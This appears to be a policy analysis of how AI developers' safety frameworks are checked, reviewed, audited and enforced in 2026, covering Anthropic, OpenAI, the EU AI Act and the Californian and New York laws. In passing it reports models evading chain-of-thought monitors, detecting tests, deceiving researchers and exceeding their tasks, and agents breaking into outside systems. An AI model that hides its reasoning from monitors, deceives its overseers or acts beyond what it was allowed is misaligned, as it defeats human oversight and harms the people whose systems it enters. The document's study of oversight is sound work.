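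In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

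A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the companies that scored zero on model weights also do little model development. The 17% therefore probably understates how well companies protect their models, but public documents don't show by how much.

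High scores, by contrast, may overstate what companies have done, because they rest on the companies' own accounts, as the grades under the EU disinformation code did. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and might have done much of this anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done within about six months of making a commitment. These reports would give outsiders more information, but it would still come from the companies themselves.

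Outsiders can spot some breaches without help. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share them. Other lapses become public only if the company admits them. In its 2024 review of its own record, Anthropic disclosed several besides the tests it had finished three days late:

- It had replaced some of the test tasks named in its policy, arguably without making a required update to the policy.
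- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

An outsider could hardly have found the second lapse, so Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting to it. But the company also chose what to look for, decided that every lapse posed minimal risk, and dealt with some of them by loosening the rule.

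### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic now does more than most developers to explain its decisions. Its Risk Reports present evidence about its models' abilities, describe how well its safeguards work, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. They also cover some models it uses only internally. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, consider these reports a real gain in transparency, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

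The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The policy therefore requires no outside review of a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold, or of an unredacted report on a model far above it.

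Since 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They receive an almost unredacted report and may publish criticism that does not reveal confidential information. These terms are strong, but the trust had not requested a review of the report Anthropic published in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

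Anthropic invited METR to review one section of its first Risk Report, from February 2026. That section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, because the model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer informative. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the evidence inadequate. On the key question, the lowest answer available was a less than 50% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and it would have looked as if nobody expected the model to reach that level.

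Anthropic followed up individually with five employees who had at first given a different answer, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", which readers of the public report could not have known.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated research during months of public use. A reviewer of an unreleased model would have much less evidence of this kind. METR's arrangement was also weaker than the one in Anthropic's current policy, because Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could at least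 have noticed if the review had been suppressed.

Reviewers can also miss what a report omits. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

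The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. An expert who read all of it would probably not have found the gap, but someone with access to the systems might have. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, which is evidence that self-reporting can reveal serious failures. However, it did so at least eleven months after the gap opened, and only after publishing a report that was too reassuring.

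### Compliance reviews

Anthropic has also promised to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewer might check that a Risk Report came out on time and that the right people approved it, but not whether its conclusions were correct. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the findings.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe three ways such reviews could work, which differ mainly in how much the reviewer sees and how much the public learns.

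| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI testing organisation | An accounting firm and experts in each field |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company governs itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
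| If the company fell short | No delay to its plans | Some delays until it complies in a few key areas | Some delays until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would give the public less information than platforms gave under the EU disinformation code. The comprehensive version could uncover failures like the missing filters, because its reviewers would examine the systems themselves. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. But in the hate speech tests, companies answered notices faster when they knew a test was coming. A review on a fixed date could have the same effect, so some unannounced checks would be useful.

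Even a thorough compliance review can only check whether a company did what its framework promised. If the company promised only that it "may consider" a pause, a reviewer can never find that it broke the promise. A company with a weak framework could therefore get a perfect result, as the food companies did with their narrow pledges.

### Audits and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader check, in which auditors would test a company's safety and security claims and also judge its practices against outside standards. They would need secure access to non-public information, such as model internals, training processes, records of computing use, and staff interviews. They would examine the company as a whole, since a model can cause harm before its release.

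The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. It would be the starting point for all frontier developers. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

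The levels would help readers interpret a clean audit, because a level 1 auditor might never learn of a failed test that the company hid. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. For example, when METR finished its review in April, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

Some of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that could win business from audits, including METR and Apollo Research. But their argument that companies should not check themselves fits the record of the content codes. ACMA spent years asking Australian platforms for better figures and still could not verify the ones it got. The hate speech testers learned more with far less cooperation, because they gathered the evidence themselves.

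### Whether the test results are right

The clearest outside check of a developer's own rating came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattacks in September 2026, along with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and an older model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, in which a model has to break into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm.

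| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The test network had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so a real attack could be harder. The test also covers only part of OpenAI's definition of Critical. It comes close to testing whether a model can carry out new kinds of attack, but not whether it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical real-world systems.

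*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private tester Irregular, gives some evidence about unknown flaws. It reports on attempts to break into real software and hardware. Like the other tester, Irregular found a large improvement. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on none of the hardest group, called "elite".

As with the hate speech tests, outsiders wrote AISI's test, ran it and published the results for each named model. But AISI needed more help from the company being tested. Anyone with an account could report a hateful post, whereas only OpenAI could give AISI versions of its models without their cyber safeguards, or access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A developer that expected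 an embarrassing result could refuse to take part, though refusing might look suspicious.

Outside testers can also confirm a dangerous ability more easily than they can rule one out. One success is enough to show that a model can break into a network. But a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 54% chance of failing 12 runs in a row, and an attacker could keep trying. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which could make their results misleading. AISI's test confirmed a rating that OpenAI had already announced, against its commercial interest. Outside testing matters more when a developer says that its model is below a threshold, but in those cases a test that finds no dangerous ability gives less certainty.

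### Secrecy and the shortage of reviewers

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Details of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone build one, and a description of security measures could help a thief. Reviewers can create risks too. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests.

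These reasons justify limiting who sees the evidence, but not making the company its only judge. Banks and cloud providers also hold sensitive data, and they routinely let private firms check their security. In a 2025 trial, Anthropic gave METR the redacted parts of a risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). The public could then learn whether an outsider thought the redactions hid anything important, without seeing the redacted text.

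Secrecy still makes audits weaker than the hate speech tests in one respect. When campaign groups doubted the official hate speech results, they ran their own tests and compared the two. Nobody can repeat a confidential audit in this way, so the public has to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and ways to pay for audits that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

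The supply of reviewers is a more immediate problem. Anthropic says no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing Risk Reports. Reviewers need to understand dangerous capabilities and how tests can mislead, and they must be independent of the developers. METR took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April, to review one section of one report. If all twelve developers with frameworks published reports as often as Anthropic has promised to, there would be 24 to 48 full reports to review each year.

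Williams and Freund suggest that a commitment from Anthropic to work with outside reviewers would encourage new reviewing organisations to form, because they could count on having a client. Governments could also expand their own testing teams, as OpenAI urges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Public money would make testers less dependent on developers, but a government can also stop checking when that suits its negotiations with the industry, as the European Commission did when it cancelled its hate speech tests.

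## Escalation in AI frameworks: what follows a crossed threshold or a broken promise

Outside checks achieve little unless the problems they find have consequences. A framework has to cover what happens when a model crosses a capability threshold and what happens when the developer breaks one of its own rules. In the first case, the developer should add safeguards, hold back the release or stop work. OpenAI and Anthropic have written at length about crossed thresholds, and both had to make decisions about dangerous models in 2026, but they have written far less about what should happen if they break their own rules.

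### How OpenAI handled Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Once it has specified them, it can resume development, but it must have adequate safeguards in place while work continues. OpenAI had not specified the Critical safeguards when it published the framework in April 2025, and it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical.

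| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Summer | Paused some frontier training for two weeks after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 6 August | Concluded at night that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra |
| 7 August | Announced this, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Published a statement on how it was pacing development |
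| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI slowed work on Astra but never stopped it entirely. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused "some portions" of the work and that a release was still to come.

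Whether a partial pause was enough is debatable. Read literally, the framework did not yet require a halt in August, because OpenAI had not rated Astra Critical. By the time it did, it considered its new safeguards sufficient. On a more cautious reading, a company that cannot rule out the Critical level should act as if the model had reached it. OpenAI would then have had to halt completely until it had specified a Critical standard. Its announcements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September list many new safeguards but do not mention the expected update to the framework.

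The Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part, also explains some of the delays. After the two-week pause, OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter requirements for them. It was still holding back some smaller runs on 1 September. We can't tell how much OpenAI would have done in response to test results alone, without an incident that harmed another company.

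### What changed before the release, and who approved it

OpenAI changed a good deal in those four weeks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the release, describes the new internal controls. Staff encrypted the saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. They monitored all internal work in which Astra could use tools, and alerts went to people who could stop a job. New Astra models had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them, and then went through a period of restricted use.

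For customers, OpenAI added a similar monitoring system and made the model stricter with accounts that looked risky. It also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra's refusal rate was 91.5%, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking abilities.

Some of the test results were reassuring. In one set of tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

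Other results were worrying. Much of the new monitoring relies on the model's "chain of thought", the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. OpenAI found that Astra controlled this text better than its predecessor did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of how Astra behaves as an agent.

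OpenAI was therefore relying more on monitoring just as its model became harder to monitor. The company argued that the evasion mostly occurred when testers asked for it, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. One commentary, *GPT 6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, accepts the Critical rating but finds several of the alignment claims unjustified, including the claim that Astra can't hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It also suggests that some behaviour OpenAI presented as good news may be a warning sign.

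OpenAI made the release decision itself, and its framework does not require anyone outside the company to agree. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the leadership used an internal report to determine that the safeguards were sufficient. The public can read only a summary of that report. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily.

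Astra is still the best evidence that a crossed threshold can change what a developer does. OpenAI interrupted its work, announced an uncomfortable finding the day after reaching it, and limited what most customers could do with the model. But it released the model only 27 days after that announcement, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if adequate safeguards took a year to build.

### Decisions that did not depend on a threshold

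OpenAI went further on 28 September, confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

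OpenAI gave up more with this decision than with the August pause, because the product was finished. The loss was still limited, because the company had other new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more models the week before the cancellation.

The problem with GPT-6.1 was its behavior rather than its capabilities. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misaligned models once they cross certain thresholds, but it gives only illustrative examples of what would be enough. Outsiders therefore don't know how far GPT-6.1 fell short, and they can't check whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had to meet the same standard.

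Anthropic had made a similar choice in April, when it limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in hacking ability. It gave them access so that they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

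Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking it. Both decisions are evidence against the view that developers will release whatever they can sell. They are less informative about whether frameworks bind developers, because the companies relied on their own judgement and could decide differently next time.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

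Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI explain that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the company's promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. That version took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main argument was that a developer that pauses alone lets the least careful companies set the pace. It also gave three practical reasons.

Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped to use a crossed threshold to persuade governments and rivals to act, and evidence this uncertain was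 unlikely to persuade them.

Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected, and some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it argued that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

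Williams and Freund add that the old rule, by making a crossed threshold so expensive, gave Anthropic a reason not to admit to one.

### The escape clause and the argument over the change

The old promise had an exception from the start. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have had to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

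Anthropic could have left the promise in place and used this exception when needed. Williams and Freund think that would have been worse, because the company would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise that nobody will follow.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that publishes a report admitting high risk and then goes ahead will probably face less public scrutiny, and less risk of government action, than one that breaks a clear promise to pause. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. But Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they came to think that its Risk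 Reports and new public list of safety goals make up for some of the loss.

Many critics had understood the pause as binding and complained that Anthropic had let them believe it. In their view, a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient was never a commitment. The footnote with the exception is only a partial answer, since few readers would have taken a footnote as the main rule. Williams and Freund add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation, though they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult.

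Anthropic's timing resembles that of the companies that withdrew from measures in the EU disinformation code shortly before auditors could test them. It wrote that it was restructuring its policy "before we reach these higher levels". Unlike the platforms, which cut measures they had already accepted and were supposed to be carrying out, Anthropic cut duties that had not yet begun. It also explained its reasons much more fully than most of the platforms did.

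Astra later partly tested the collective-action argument. OpenAI slowed down on its own and was back with a leading model within a month, so a company in that position can evidently pause briefly without falling behind for long. But Anthropic's argument was about safeguards that no company can build alone, and Astra did not need any of those.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 kept some duties to delay but made them depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also has a clause about competitors, and TikTok attached a similar condition to the EU disinformation code.

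| Promise | Starting point | What rivals would have to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Strict safeguards | Be about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may loosen its own |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Strict safeguards | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may loosen its own, within limits |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Looser safeguards | Show that they can contain catastrophic risk | Anthropic must match them, and delay if necessary |
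| TikTok, 2025 | No duty | Keep the same fact-checking measures | TikTok keeps them too |

The default matters because companies know little about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic's 2024 policy kept the strict rule in force if nobody could tell what rivals were doing. In the same situation, the looser rule applies under the 2026 policy, which requires Anthropic to delay only if it has "strong evidence" about its rivals. The company concedes that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its best judgement.

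Anthropic also doesn't have to delay under this clause if even one rival with an equally capable model can't show that it has contained the risk, because the clause requires evidence about all such rivals. A separate clause requires a delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone, but it would not apply when rivals have equally capable models. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay while it does so.

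OpenAI's clause has firmer limits. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI was at 8 when a rival released a comparable model at 3. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could not drop to 2, but it could drop to 4, so a less careful rival could still lead it to halve its safeguards.

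TikTok's condition is easier to check than either, because the European Commission published the measures that each company accepted. But TikTok may never have had to carry out what it had offered, because Google was rejecting fact-checking measures for YouTube, an obvious competitor, at about the same time.

Conditional promises make sense when every company would like to be careful but is afraid of being the only one. But if two developers each promise to be strict once the other is, both can keep their word while neither becomes strict. To avoid this, one has to become strict first, or an outsider has to confirm that both have done so.

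### When the company breaks its own rule

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on employees to report breaches. Any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation and ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The company promises to investigate and, if the report is right, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action".

Anthropic uses the same phrase, but its version 3.0 describes the process in more detail. Staff can report anonymously and have a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. Anthropic promises that it will protect people who report and will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

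Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including unfounded ones. If a report is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and "may" also tell the public. An outsider who hears nothing therefore can't tell whether there were no serious breaches or whether Anthropic chose not to announce them.

These channels are valuable because employees can see things that no outside tester can. Anthropic's offer of anonymity may matter a good deal, since drug company employees complained under Britain's confidential scheme but not under Sweden's. But when an employee reports a breach, the company still judges itself.

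A company can also avoid a breach by changing the rule before breaking it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it could announce a looser rule and start using it the same day. It must also record each change, which at least makes such a revision visible.

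### Who hears about an incident

Neither company's voluntary framework sets a deadline for telling the victims of an accident. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

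The breach may not have violated OpenAI's framework. A minor intrusion into one portal falls far below the framework's definition of severe harm. The breach could happen without any model crossing a threshold, and OpenAI had not promised in the framework to warn the owner of a system its agent had entered. A company can therefore follow its framework while a foreign government waits months to learn of an intrusion into its systems.

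OpenAI was much quicker to report on Astra. It told the White House and the public by the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical, although Astra had not attacked anyone. Part of the delay in the Medicare case may have come before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. Even so, the contrast suggests that a company reports a danger sooner when it has a prepared procedure and can present the report as evidence of caution, which it cannot do when admitting that its agent has already caused trouble.

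### The missing penalty

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a specific penalty for breaking its framework. "Corrective action" could mean anything from dismissing an executive to rewriting a checklist. A confirmed breach does not automatically delay a release, cost the company money or bring in an outside investigator. SaferAI graded twelve frameworks and gave these two companies the highest overall scores, so the others are unlikely to set much stricter penalties.

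Under an AI framework, the company that broke the rule also chooses the consequence. Even the weaker content codes gave that decision to someone else. British drug companies paid a charge when the industry's panel ruled against them, and an independent committee removed X from Australia's disinformation code, though both penalties were weak.

Boards could provide some of the missing pressure by dismissing the people responsible, as could staff who resign in protest or customers who leave. These consequences depend on people finding out about the breach and caring about it, and the companies decide how much to disclose under their frameworks.

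A developer could write a real penalty into its framework. For example, it could promise to publish every confirmed breach within 30 days and to postpone its next major release until an outside reviewer agreed that it had fixed the problem. This promise would burden only a company that expected to break its rules, or that feared a reviewer would find breaches where it saw none. Unless someone outside the company controlled the rule, the company could still repeal it before it took effect, much as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

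## The laws now standing behind AI frameworks

A developer that breaks its framework chooses its own penalty, but since 2026 public authorities in California and the EU have also been able to impose one. Legal backing came sooner for AI frameworks than for the EU disinformation code, which became auditable 81 months after its first signatures. Anthropic's first framework took effect in September 2023. California's law took effect 27 months after that framework, and the EU's enforcement powers 34 months after it.

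### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

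Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework, applies it, and reports on its models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office receives the full framework, while the public may see only a summary. The Washington think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation, than any American state law.

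Signing the Code is voluntary. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the Code. Other companies have to show it another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company that refuses to sign still has the same duties, whereas no law backed the disinformation code in its early years, when platforms rejected parts of it.

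The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the riskiest models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests a week later and reports that they went to more than 30 companies. The office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request.

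### California and New York

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened experts to advise on a replacement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

The replacement, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's four main duties. A large developer must publish a framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

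| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on severity | 15 days, or less if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | Same as California |
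| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 lets a company decide most of what to promise in its framework. Once the company has published the framework, it breaks the law if it does not follow it or misleads the public about following it. The company can still withdraw a promise or make other changes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

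The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of yearly revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, about twice the share of sales that British drug companies paid for breaking their advertising code. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $300 million. California could seek a separate fine for each violation, but it would need 300 fines of $1 million to match that.

Requirements for outside audits were too controversial to survive in California or New York. California legislators added one in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York legislators removed theirs after fierce opposition. Illinois legislators kept one in a bill they approved in 2026. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies were already doing became law. Mirroring existing practices made the laws easier to pass, but it also means that those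 practices largely determined what the laws require.

### Two documents at each company

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It said the framework would meet its legal duties and the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Unlike the policy, the framework includes levels for cyberattacks.

In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Less than two months after the law took effect, the company openly dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. SB 53 did not prevent this because Anthropic had chosen another document as its legal framework.

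OpenAI has a similar pair. The Frontier Governance Framework is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code, while the Preparedness Framework remains voluntary. OpenAI says the voluntary document is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and sometimes goes beyond the law. The table compares their main clauses.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Stricter text |
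|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Legal |
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, some without settled levels | Legal |
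| Biological, chemical and cyber thresholds | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3, in nearly the same words | Neither |
| A model at the top level | OpenAI must halt development until it has specified the safeguards | No explicit halt, but no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Voluntary |
| Models used only inside the company | A Critical model needs safeguards during development | Covered "in some cases" | Voluntary |
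| Less careful rivals | OpenAI may loosen its safeguards, within limits | No such exception | Legal |
| Incidents | No deadline for telling anyone outside | OpenAI reports to the authorities by the legal deadline | Legal |
| Staff who report a violation | OpenAI promises to investigate | Staff can report incidents, but there is no process for violations of the framework | Voluntary |

The legal document is stricter on four subjects and the voluntary one on three, so OpenAI did not simply write a weaker version for regulators. But only the voluntary document includes a duty to halt development, the most demanding promise in either. The legal document's lack of a process for staff matters less, because SB 53 itself protects whistleblowers.

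Platforms did something similar under the disinformation code, cutting their substantive measures more deeply than their administrative ones before audits began. OpenAI, however, has kept its more demanding promises in a document that regulators do not enforce directly. Companies have a reasonable argument for such a split, because lawyers would remove anything ambitious or experimental from a safety policy if every sentence could lead to a fine. But a company can also use the voluntary document to reassure the public and the legal one to defend itself in court.

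A regulator would find some parts of the legal document much easier to enforce than others. OpenAI has to review the framework at least once every 12 months, and decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. A missed deadline would be easy to prove. It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI had released a model whose remaining risk exceeded "acceptable levels", since OpenAI judges what is acceptable.

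The document requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risk acceptable and in what circumstances that reasoning might no longer hold. Investigators can then test that reasoning. However, the document says only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. OpenAI's full framework for the EU may go further, but it is not public.

### The first claim that a company broke its framework

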